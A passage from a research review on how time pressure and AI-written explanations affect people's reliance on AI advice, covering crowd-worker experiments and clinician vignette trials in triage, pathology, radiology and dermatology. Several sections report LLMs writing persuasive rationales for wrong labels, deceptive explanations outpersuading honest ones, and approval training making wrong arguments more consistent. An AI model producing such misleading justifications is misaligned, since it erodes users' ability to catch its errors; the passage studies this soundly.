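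The averages from the two experiments fit this account. With timers, the AI-first groups had nearly identical results, with 56% overreliance and 39 seconds per alien in the small experiment and 59% and 41 seconds in the large one. Without timers, the results differed much more, with 51% and 48 seconds in the small experiment and 41% and 76 seconds in the large one. Half of the participants in the small experiment started with a timed block, and the rest had only one block before their first timer, so three quarters of the untimed blocks came after a timed one. Practice may also have sped people up, but participants in the large experiment who never saw a timer had 20 minutes to practise too, and they still averaged 76 seconds.

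The larger experiment is therefore the better guide to what pressure does to people who are not used to it. The smaller one raises the separate worry that a doctor who learns to accept recommendations quickly on a crowded evening may keep doing so on a quiet night. It also casts some doubt on testing staff without time pressure. People's overreliance in a first block with timers predicted who would overrely later, but their overreliance in a first block without timers did not. These comparisons involved only 41 and 59 people, so the failed prediction could easily be due to chance.

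Within the larger experiment, people who overrelied in the first ten minutes tended to overrely in the last ten, whether or not they had timers. Personality questionnaires hardly predicted who would overrely. Among the heavier overreliers under time pressure, answering first seemed to raise accuracy on hard puzzles from 55% to 70%, while the other participants got no such benefit. Swaroop and colleagues' analysis was exploratory, and the group saw a random mixture of formats, so the result is better treated as a hypothesis to test than as a finding.

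The effect of the short reasons is unknown because no group received recommendations without them. Swaroop and colleagues also point out that the screen showed everything needed to solve the puzzle, whereas real doctors also use their own knowledge.

### Time for the first look and time for the final decision

In a human-first decision, a deadline can shorten the time between the case appearing and the operator's own answer, the time between the recommendation appearing and the final decision, or both. A single clock does not distinguish between these two periods.

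In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) separately varied the time people had for a first look and for the final decision. The effect of a shorter first look depended on the task. Less time for the final decision made people less likely to follow the AI, whereas time pressure increased reliance among the participants who played doctors to aliens and saw the AI's advice first.

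Both results could arise because people who run out of time keep whatever answer is already in front of them, which is the machine's with AI-first advice and their own with human-first advice. Cao and colleagues found that participants generally stuck to their first responses. For AI-first advice, Swaroop and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with more time were better able to move away from the AI's recommendation towards their own knowledge. This account would also explain why timers had less effect on the human-first group in the alien experiment. Those participants were short of time in both periods, which may have made them more willing to give up their first answer but also more likely to skip revising it. None of these experiments tested this explanation directly.

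Relying less on the software is not an improvement when the software is right. Suppose the triage doctor has already chosen level 4 for the man with the aching arm, and with five seconds left the software correctly proposes level 2 because he is sweating. She will probably keep level 4. That mistake would be underreliance, and the deadline would have caused it, just as it causes overreliance when the software's proposal comes first.

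### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 28 pathology staff, including 25 pathologists. More than half of the group had over 15 years of experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an estimate from an image-recognition model. The model, trained on breast cancer images, was very accurate on about half of the test images and made substantial errors on the rest. Its explanation consisted of coloured dots on the cells it had detected and a typical example of each kind of cell, without any argument in words.

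Half of the images had a ten-second timer and blurred after 7.5 seconds. Participants could still enter an answer afterwards. The researchers measured reliance as how far each person's second estimate moved from the first towards the model's, on a scale from 0 (no movement) to 1 (full adoption). Mean reliance was 0.49 without the timer and 0.55 with it, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.005 on a one-tailed test, which looks for a change in one direction only, and about 0.01 on a two-tailed test).

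This fits the pattern for AI-first advice, since the model's estimate appeared with the image in the second round, two weeks after participants made their first estimates. But some of the rise from 0.49 to 0.55 may be noise. Hurried estimates are probably more erratic, so a person's two estimates of the same image would lie further apart even if they ignored the model, and the formula counts that distance as reliance.

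That measure also counts helpful reliance, such as moving towards an accurate estimate. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same experiment to look for harm. They treated an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that direct DNA sequencing requires. They then counted the cases in which a person's unaided estimate was right but the model's estimate and the person's aided estimate were both wrong. These cases made up about 7% of the aided estimates. They were no more common under time pressure, but the errors were larger. Since 7% of 560 aided estimates is about 39 cases, or 20 per condition, the experiment could have detected only a large difference in frequency. Some of the 39 may also have been ordinary inconsistency, since nobody made a second estimate without the model.

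On average, the model improved the pathologists' accuracy and offset part of the accuracy they lost under the timer. More experienced participants relied on it less. Pathologists followed a wrong estimate most closely when it resembled their own earlier mistake. The researchers had expected time pressure to strengthen this bias, but it weakened it somewhat. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that people in a hurry follow the model whether or not it agrees with them. If so, the timer weakened a safeguard for these experts, because disagreement with the model often prompts a second look.

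### When the machine also writes an argument

Haduong and Smith (2025), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, combined a deadline with a fluent rationale, though their 302 participants were crowd workers. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task on which people do barely better than chance. They answered first, then saw the AI's classification and could change their answers. One group saw the classification alone, another saw it with the words that influenced it highlighted, and a third read a rationale from ChatGPT (January 2025 version).

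A much simpler program, not ChatGPT, classified the reviews. The researchers told ChatGPT which label to justify, and it could have justified the other one. In one rationale, ChatGPT wrote that a review was deceptive because it praised the hotel too much and mentioned no drawbacks. All of the reviews in the experiment were positive, so that reason would have fitted many of them. The researchers also chose the reviews so that the program was wrong on half of them, which made it far less reliable than most programs that anyone would deploy.

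Each person judged eight reviews under each of three payment schemes. The ordinary scheme paid a bonus for a correct answer. A second also deducted money for a wrong answer, and a third paid the bonus only for correct answers within 30 seconds. Haduong and Smith measured how often people whose first answer was wrong took correct advice, and how often people whose first answer was right resisted wrong advice.

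Without a deadline, the written rationales improved both measures. This is surprising because they were written to support a given label, right or wrong, and the reason can't be determined from the experiment. Perhaps some readers noticed that a rationale for a wrong label fitted the review badly. With the 30-second limit, both measures fell significantly in the group that read rationales (p < 0.01 for each, uncorrected for multiple comparisons). If rationales helped because people compared them with the review, a deadline would plausibly remove the benefit, since the comparison takes time.

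Under time pressure, participants took less of the right advice and resisted less of the wrong advice, so they became worse at telling the two apart. Greater deference alone would have led them to take more of both. Some did defer, including one who wrote that they "just went with it" in the timed cases, but others must have kept wrong first answers despite correct advice. The evidence is thin, though. Only four of the eight reviews in each scheme came with correct advice, and people probably started out wrong on about two of those, so each person's score for taking good advice depended on a couple of decisions. In fuller statistical models, pressure was associated with weaker resistance to wrong advice and slightly lower accuracy, but had no clear effect on how often people took right advice.

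People hurried more than the time limit required, taking 20 seconds on average in the timed cases compared with 30 under the ordinary scheme. A visible clock therefore seems to do some harm beyond reducing the time available. When people risked losing money, they spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed, at least on a task for which they had little skill.

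A rationale can also use up the time available before a deadline. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), persuasive LLM explanations made response times longer and more variable without improving average accuracy. They increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on correct ones. The experiment did not test deadlines, but it suggests that people do not necessarily spend the extra time checking the predictions.

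Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, varied both the deadline and access to an LLM. Their 393 participants, again crowd workers, played city councillors deciding whether to accept a company's offer to settle a water contamination case. They had seven documents of mixed quality and wrote an essay defending their decision. The time limit was either 10 or 30 minutes. People in a pilot study took about 20 minutes when they could choose how long to spend, so only the shorter limit was a real deadline. A chatbot running GPT-4o, a model from 2024, answered questions about the documents. The essay score mainly counts valid arguments and references to the documents.

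| Access to the chatbot | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

People who had the chatbot from the start did best of any group with 10 minutes and worst with 30 minutes. This reversal is statistically significant, but few of the individual differences are. With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start did significantly better than those who had it only at the end, but not significantly better than those who had no chatbot. None of the differences at 30 minutes is significant. In the 10-minute session, people who had the chatbot only at the end had it for a little over three minutes, and 38% of them reported that they couldn't use it effectively.

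As in the experiment with the aliens, the chatbot helped most when people had too little time to do the work themselves. But it did not recommend a decision for people to accept or reject, and Zhi and colleagues found no instance of it misrepresenting a document in their tests. The scoring also rewarded arguments, which favoured people who had a chatbot to list them. In the 30-minute groups, people who had the chatbot throughout correctly judged the trustworthiness of 34.0% of the documents, compared with 44.3% for those without it. This is the result most relevant to checking, and it suggests that even with ample time, people with constant help paid less attention to whether the sources deserved belief.

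Wen and colleagues' test of approval training also combined LLM arguments with a time limit, but all readers had the same three minutes, so the test cannot isolate the effect of the limit.

### When more reliance does harm

Time pressure most clearly raised reliance when the recommendation came first, checking it took real work, and the deadline covered the whole decision. Whether the extra reliance does harm depends on which recommendations people start to accept. If there are only two possible answers, and acceptance of right and wrong recommendations rises by the same number of percentage points, accuracy improves whenever the machine is right more than half the time. But the two increases often can't be equal, because an operator who already accepts nearly every right recommendation can accept few more.

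In a hypothetical example, two operators use a machine that is right in 80 of 100 cases. Given enough time, the skilled operator accepts 95% of the right recommendations and 30% of the wrong ones. Under time pressure, these rates rise to 98% and 50%, and accuracy falls by 1.6 percentage points. The unskilled operator's rates rise from 70% and 40% to 85% and 55%, and accuracy rises by 9 points. Time pressure helps the unskilled operator, who was rejecting good advice, but hurts the skilled one, who could tell good advice from bad. This difference is a reason for caution about applying results from students and crowd workers to doctors, although the pathologists' results are too uncertain to settle the matter.

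Accuracy and harm can also rise together. Suppose, as in the earlier triage example, that accepting a wrong recommendation does 1,000 units of harm and rejecting a right one does 100. Under pressure, the unskilled operator accepts three more wrong recommendations per 100 cases, which adds 3,000 units of harm, and rejects 12 fewer right ones, which prevents 1,200. The hospital's accuracy would rise by 9 percentage points, but harm to its patients would rise by 1,800 units per 100 cases.

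That comparison, however, is with the same operator working without time pressure, and an emergency department can't always give doctors more time. If a doctor has only one minute, the alternative to relying on the software is her own judgement after one minute. In the alien puzzles, people with timers scored 51% alone and 74% with AI-first advice, so the advice helped considerably even though they accepted more than half of its bad recommendations. Without help, a doctor should lose less accuracy than they did, because she can recognise patterns she has seen many times.

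## Laboratory experiments on explanations without a deadline

An operator without a deadline can read an explanation and check it against the case, so if explanations can help people notice mistakes, the effect should appear in these experiments. Most participants were crowd workers, and only some of the explanations were in prose.

### More acceptance of right and wrong advice

By 2020, several experiments had found that people decide more accurately when an AI explains its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts*, pointed out that in these experiments the AI alone was more accurate than people using its advice. In one of them, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% of the time with the AI's help, but the AI alone scored 87.0%. When the AI is that much more accurate than people, even an uninformative explanation raises their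 accuracy if it makes them accept more advice.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good. Crowd workers judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). The advice came from RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that classifies text but doesn't write it. It was right about 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. Everyone who received advice also saw a confidence score, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was a set of highlighted words or phrases. For LSAT questions, it was an argument of one or two sentences, which a person wrote because no automated method could produce a reasonable one. Each format had about 100 participants.

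The AI's advice improved accuracy. People judging beer reviews scored 89% with the advice and the confidence score, compared with 82% for people working alone. Adding explanations did not measurably improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, an explanation of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The LSAT result is more relevant to the triage doctor because its explanations were short written rationales. Of the participants shown one version of these rationales, 63% said the AI's assistance had helped them, compared with 45% of those who saw only the confidence score, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

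Book reviews were an exception, because explanations raised accuracy by 5 percentage points when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of these mistakes were obvious to participants, who learned after each review whether they had been right and may have come to distrust the AI. A few unusual reviews could also explain the difference between beers and books, however many people judged them. All participants in a task saw the same cases, and the AI was wrong on eight beer reviews, eight book reviews and seven LSAT questions.

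### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) replied that experiments like this one had tested explanations that did not save people any work. Judging an argument for an LSAT answer takes about as much effort as answering the question, so people will sometimes skip it and accept the AI's answer. They argue that people choose whether to overrely on AI by weighing the effort of checking against what they gain from it, so an explanation should reduce overreliance if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone.

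They tested this in five experiments with 731 crowd workers. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time suggested one. In some conditions, a highlighted line showed the AI's route from the start to that exit. Whenever the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall. Checking the suggestion without the line meant solving the maze, but with the line people only had to follow it and check whether it crossed a wall.

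In the first experiment, with 340 people, the line made no clear difference in small mazes (10 by 10 squares) or medium ones (25 by 25). In large mazes (50 by 50), it reduced overreliance and, in an exploratory analysis, also raised accuracy. Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted that it would reduce overreliance in medium mazes too. It seems an explanation has to save people a lot of work before they behave differently.

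The second experiment replaced the line with written directions, such as "left, left, up, right". These contain the same information, but the reader has to keep her place in the list while tracing each step in the maze. Overreliance was higher than with the line and no different from that with no explanation. A third, exploratory experiment was designed to make the AI's mistakes even easier to see. The table shows the results for large mazes.

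| What participants saw with the suggested exit | People | Overreliance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 85 | Highest, with written directions |
| Written directions | 85 | About the same as with nothing |
| A line along the whole route | 85 | Lower |
| A line that stopped where it crossed a wall | 16 | Lower than with nothing; not clearly lower than with the whole line |
| A line that turned blue where it crossed a wall | 15 | 0% |

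The 0% error rate comes from only about 45 decisions, three wrong suggestions for each of fifteen people, and a true rate of 5% would produce no errors in that many decisions about one time in ten. More importantly, the program could turn the line blue only because it had detected that the route crossed a wall. Software that can detect its own mistakes that reliably could withdraw the wrong suggestions, so nobody would need to check them.

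In the fourth experiment, 114 participants earned one cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. If the AI is right 80% of the time, checking every suggestion perfectly earns a participant about 0.2 cents more per maze than accepting them all at the lower rate, and about 10 cents more at the higher rate. Participants overrelied on the AI less at the higher rate. In the last experiment, participants put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to understand and on explanations for harder mazes.

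These results are consistent with the condition given earlier for when checking is worth the effort. The line makes checking easier and more likely to catch a mistake, while the bonus raises the cost of missing one. The results are also evidence against the claim that explanations always increase overreliance or leave it unchanged.

The implications of the maze results for prose are less clear. A list of turns isn't an argument, and it failed because matching it against the maze was tedious. A written rationale can sometimes be easy to check, as when the triage paragraph says that the man's pulse is normal and the doctor can look at the monitor. But the line through the maze shows the whole route, so any mistake has to be somewhere on it. In the triage paragraph, every fact may be correct and the mistake may be the omission of the sweating and the aching arm. To discover that, the doctor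 has to read the nurse's notes, which the paragraph might have saved her from doing. So an explanation needs to be easy to check and to contain the mistake in a form that the check would find.

### Rationales that an LLM writes

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* tested written explanations that mostly fail this condition. Its 320 lay participants saw a table of facts about a person and predicted whether a student would pass a course, or whether an adult earned more than a certain income. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o supplied predictions, which were right about 70% of the time. One group saw only the prediction. The others also read a rationale written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive tone. The rationale interpreted facts already in the table, so readers had to weigh the same facts again to check it.

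Only the neutral rationales clearly raised reliance on the AI above the level for predictions alone (p = 0.03), although the researchers had expected reliance to increase as the rationales became more persuasive. Reliance tapered off with the extremely persuasive rationales, perhaps because the exaggerated language put people off. Hospital software would presumably write in a neutral tone, so it could still raise reliance.

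Accuracy did not measurably change. Since there were only two possible answers, the extra predictions people accepted must have been split about evenly between right and wrong. For example, if 70 of 100 predictions are right and a rationale leads people to accept three more right ones and three more wrong ones, acceptance rises by about 4 percentage points for right predictions and 10 for wrong ones. This is only a rough guide because the experiment could have missed a small gain in accuracy, but an exploratory analysis of the actual decisions showed a similar pattern.

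The same paper also cites an earlier test in which people understood how a model had reached its output much better from LLM narratives than from the technical explanations behind them. The narratives did not affect whether people agreed with the model. For an operator who has to accept or reject a recommendation, this understanding is useful only if it changes the decisions that should be changed.

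*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) tested honest and deceptive explanations on 1,192 people, who each made 20 judgements. False classifications were more persuasive with an explanation than without one, and deceptive explanations were even more persuasive than honest ones. If that held for triage software, the ratio in Bayes' rule would be below 1, and a convincing explanation would be a reason for the doctor to trust the recommendation less.

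It probably doesn't hold as strongly. The experiment measured changes in belief, and people who already believe a true statement can't be persuaded much further. Triage software also isn't designed to deceive anyone. But an LLM that has to justify a triage level the software has already chosen will produce arguments for it whether or not it is correct, as ChatGPT did with the hotel reviews.

### Stricter judges of new ideas

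The experiments so far used tasks with a known answer. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, studied a judgement that people can reasonably disagree about. Their 228 evaluators screened 48 early-stage innovations entered in a social innovation challenge at MIT and made 3,002 decisions to pass or reject a proposal. The evaluators worked without AI, with an LLM's recommendation alone, or with the recommendation and a written rationale.

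Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's account of the research, reports that evaluators without AI made the same decision as the LLM 54% of the time. With AI, agreement was roughly 75% whether or not evaluators saw a rationale, so the recommendation alone accounted for most of the increase. The rationale mainly changed how people responded to advice to reject. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, a press report on a newer version of the paper, reports that evaluators followed more of the LLM's rejections when it gave reasons, which "substantially" increased the number of good proposals they turned down.

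Okoone adds that fewer weak proposals got through. If so, the rationales made evaluators stricter but no better at telling good proposals from weak ones. Screening is meant to find promising ideas, and a rejected proposal may not get a second chance. The equivalent danger in triage is that a persuasive explanation leads staff to make an urgent patient wait.

This result calls for some caution because a "good" proposal here means one that a panel of four experts would have passed, and experts can be wrong about untried ideas. The accounts also differ on how much the AI helped. In the 2025 conference paper, both groups with AI outperformed the evaluators without it, while Wright reports that only recommendations without a rationale improved decisions. In both accounts, adding a rationale brought no improvement over the recommendation alone.

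Lane and colleagues also found that evaluators agreed more with rationales that were persuasive and with those that were consistent across the criteria for judging a proposal. Consistency is a poor guide to whether an LLM is right, however. Wen and colleagues found that training a model for approval had made its wrong arguments more consistent too.

### Twenty to fifty cases in a row

In most of these experiments, participants judged one similar case after another on the same screen, with an AI that was usually right. Someone who has checked ten suggestions and found nine correct may stop checking, and researchers will then attribute to AI advice an effect that was partly caused by the long series. The triage doctor, by contrast, might see the software's paragraph only a few times an hour, between very different patients.

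There is some evidence that habits form this quickly. In Swaroop and colleagues' smaller experiment, people kept up their faster pace after the timers disappeared.

Other results suggest that people don't simply become more careless as a series goes on. Bansal and colleagues' participants judged 50 reviews in a row, and those who saw the AI make obvious mistakes about books reported ignoring its help more than the other groups did. In the maze experiments, people with large mazes had half as many to solve as those with small and medium ones, yet they overrelied most, so difficulty evidently mattered more than the length of the series. When the bonus changed halfway through a session, people's overreliance changed too, so they could still pay attention when they had enough reason to.

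Complacency also can't easily explain a difference between two formats, because both groups saw the same series, but it could hide one. If people stop reading explanations after the first dozen cases, a good explanation and a useless one will produce similar averages, and researchers will conclude that explanations make no difference. Some of the null results may have arisen this way. To find out, researchers would have to vary the length of the series from person to person and show the same wrong recommendation early to some people and late to others. Bansal and colleagues showed everyone the cases for each task in the same order, so their data can't separate the effect of a late position from the effect of a particular review.

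These experiments may also make people more suspicious of advice than they would be at work. Researchers need plenty of wrong recommendations to measure overreliance, and between 16% and 35% of the advice was wrong. In several experiments, participants learned after every case whether they had been right. A doctor whose software is wrong about one patient in 50, and who rarely hears what happened to her patients, has much less to keep her alert.

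### From free time to a single minute

Crowd workers spent about a minute on each LSAT question, which is as long as the triage doctor has. But the workers chose to stop after a minute, while the doctor may need three. These experiments therefore can't show how much a deadline increases overreliance, but they do give us reason to expect a deadline to affect some explanations more than others.

If people check when checking is easy enough, a shortage of time should make them skip the laborious checks first. An operator with a few seconds could still follow a line through a maze but would probably give up on a list of 60 turns. Prose that takes as long to assess as the case itself would then be worse than no explanation. Haduong and Smith's experiment also suggests this, since its written rationales lost their benefit under the 30-second limit. In the experiment with GPT-4o's rationales, participants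 took longer to respond to the most persuasive ones, but the recorded times exclude most of the reading because timing started only after the whole text had appeared.

Professional knowledge, however, can make omissions easier to detect. A lay reader can't tell what a paragraph about chest pain ought to mention, but an emergency doctor knows to ask about sweating and pain in the arm. If she reads the paragraph with those questions already in mind, she might notice within seconds that it mentions neither. None of these experiments tested how often doctors read this way, or whether they still do when the waiting room is full.

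## Vignette trials with clinicians

An emergency doctor who knows what a paragraph about chest pain should mention may notice that it omits the patient's sweating. Finding out whether doctors do this requires testing them, and almost all the trials so far are vignette studies. Several test only the effect of wrong advice. A few also vary the explanation, and their results seem to conflict.

### Wrong advice about medical images

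In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign each of 50 mammograms a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting breast images. A sham AI suggested a category for each. It was right about the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, and wrong about 12 of the next 40. According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), the system also displayed a heat map, but it gave no argument in words.

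| Radiologists' experience | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experiment had no unaided readings, so this table doesn't compare the radiologists' accuracy with their normal level. The 60-point gap in the top row combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. If inexperienced radiologists would have been right 60% of the time alone, right suggestions added 20 points and wrong ones took away 40. If they would have been right 40% of the time, right suggestions added 40 points and wrong ones took away 20. The last column also doesn't measure overreliance exactly, because a radiologist can reject a wrong suggestion and still choose another wrong BI-RADS category.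 Overreliance was therefore at most 80% in the least experienced group and at most 55% in the most experienced.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* had nine readers assess 20 brain scans with and without AI marks, some of which pointed to an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in 7 of 30 with it. The figure fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. The false marks clearly misled the inexperienced readers. The samples are tiny, however, and results from three or four experts don't prove that experts in general would resist false marks.

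AI can also do harm by failing to mark a cancer. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking experiment in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers caught) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. These are omission errors, so no rationale could have prevented them.

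The AI in these experiments was wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. Sánchez says this of the sham mammography system and adds that the readings had no consequences for anyone. He also cites an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell about equally. Some of what researchers call automation bias may just be how doctors treat a colleague's opinion when they are unsure.

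Image explanations do not seem to solve the problem. In a study by Jabbour and co-authors, reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, several hundred hospital clinicians in 13 American states each saw nine vignettes. Systematically biased AI predictions lowered their diagnostic accuracy, and image explanations did not significantly reduce the harm.

### Errors planted in an LLM's advice

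Doctors who know how LLMs go wrong might be harder to mislead. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All of them had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o, a model from 2024) if they wished. Half of the doctors had access to the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

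The doctors' reasoning scores averaged 84.9% with the original advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the original advice and 76.1% with the flawed advice.

These averages understate the effect of a planted error. A loss of 14 points over six cases amounts to about 28 points on each of the three flawed cases, if the errors did no harm on the other three. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who did may have been closer to 40 points. But the comparison group had good advice on the same cases, so part of the gap, as with the mammograms, is help that the misled doctors didn't get. Sánchez points out that the trial can't show whether the training course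 helped, since every participant had taken it. It shows only that 20 hours of training did not make doctors immune to the errors.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a similar trial with a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, and 72 doctors. All the doctors received flawed recommendations for three of six cases. Those who also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone. No group received only correct recommendations, so the trial can't show whether the newer model's mistakes were more misleading than the older one's.

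Doctors can also fail to benefit from an LLM that is right. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of a group of 50 doctors access to GPT-4 while they worked through difficult cases. According to Sánchez's summary, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance, whereas GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that doctors may have asked the model poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. If the second explanation is right, these doctors were making the opposite mistake to the doctors in Pakistan, with a similar tool.

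### The same rationales for lay people and doctors

None of these trials compared advice with a rationale to the same advice without one. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison with 623 lay people and 153 primary care doctors. Nature Medicine published the study in August 2026. The figures here come from the preprint, and DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) repeats the main ones in its account of the journal article.

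Each participant judged 12 photographs of skin. An image-recognition model supplied a diagnosis and a confidence score, which participants saw alone or with a heat map, similar images or a written rationale. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, wrote the rationales. The researchers gave it the other model's diagnosis and asked it to explain that diagnosis, whether or not it was correct, much as Haduong and Smith did with ChatGPT and the hotel reviews.

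The lay people judged whether a mole was harmless or a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The AI was right about 10 of the 12 images each person saw.

| What lay people saw with the AI's answer | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change in accuracy when the AI was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence score only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
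| LLM rationale | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Because the task had only two possible answers, the table also shows how often people accepted the AI's answer. Compared with the confidence score alone, the rationale led people to accept 4.8 percentage points more of the right answers and 6.5 points more of the wrong ones. The increase for wrong answers was statistically significant, but only narrowly (p = 0.035). The rationale mostly made people accept more of the AI's answers, whether they were right or wrong.

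Overall accuracy still rose most with the rationales, by 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the confidence score alone, because the AI was right five times out of six. On these figures, adding a rationale improves accuracy when the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. But overall accuracy is a poor guide here, because most of the improvement with AI, across all formats, came from recognising harmless moles. Participants saw equal numbers of moles and melanomas, and accuracy on moles rose by 11 points while overall accuracy rose by 6, so detection of melanomas can have improved by only about one point.

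The rationales rarely contained made-up details. Xu and colleagues found that the misleading ones often applied a vague criterion to a feature that was only partly there. For one unusual but harmless mole that the AI had called a melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half", a standard warning sign that loosely fitted the mole. Checking each statement against the photograph would not have exposed the error, because the statements were roughly true.

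The doctors had a much harder task. They typed up to three diagnoses for each image, with no patient history, and the images covered more than 30 skin conditions. Their first answer was right 11.5% of the time without AI and 33.0% with it. Wrong AI answers had almost no effect on their accuracy, whatever the format. Xu and colleagues conclude that doctors are resilient, and Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* calls their expertise a firewall.

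The data don't support that conclusion very well. A doctor who is right about one image in nine has hardly any accuracy to lose. If she replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis, she has accepted a wrong recommendation, but her score stays the same. Lay people were right 70% of the time on their own, so their accuracy could drop much further.

The doctors may also have avoided being misled because they took little of the AI's advice, even when it was correct. The AI was right about roughly 79% of the images, so doctors who put every correct suggestion first would have scored at least 79%. They scored 33%, which means that no more than about 42% of the correct suggestions became their first answer. When any of their three answers counted, they scored about 60%. Their low overreliance may therefore have come with very high underreliance.

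Doctors gained least from rationales, improving by 17.7 points compared with 25.8 for the confidence score alone. Zewe (2026), in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians did best without an explanation. This is true of the averages, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.27).

The rationales may also have helped doctors judge when they were right. The correlation between a doctor's confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with rationales, compared with 0.08 without AI. A triage doctor whose confidence tracked her accuracy this well could spend what little time she has for checking, if any, on the patients she is unsure about.

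A comparison that has attracted less attention gives firmer evidence for the value of expertise. Xu and colleagues also gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the doctors did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Both groups saw the same difficult images, so the difficulty of the task can't explain the difference.

### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

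Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, judged written reasons much more favourably. They asked 101 American radiologists to type a diagnosis for each of 20 real cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, presented with a short description and one or two scans. One group worked without AI, and the others saw output from GPT-4 (a version from February 2024) in one of three formats. The standard output named a diagnosis with a brief justification or none. The ranked list gave five diagnoses with a comment on each, as doctors often do when they write up a difficult case. The step-by-step format set out the reasoning that led to a single diagnosis.

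| | Standard output | Ranked list | Step-by-step reasons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average length in words | 63 | 209 | 189 |
| Cases in which GPT-4's first diagnosis was right, of 20 | 15 | 13 | 16 |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points | 5.0 (not significant) | 2.5 (not significant) | 12.2 |
| Wrong diagnoses accepted when the explanation was also wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

The step-by-step group also beat the standard group by 7.2 points (p = 0.040). Spitzer and colleagues think visible reasoning helped the radiologists see when GPT-4 was wrong. If so, the triage software should show its steps too.

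In the bottom row, radiologists who read a full chain of reasons accepted 30.4% of the wrong diagnoses. Those who saw the standard output accepted 30.6% when its explanation was wrong and 25.0% when its explanation was correct. Reading the full chain of reasons didn't lower radiologists' acceptance of wrong diagnoses, as it should have if it helped them catch mistakes.

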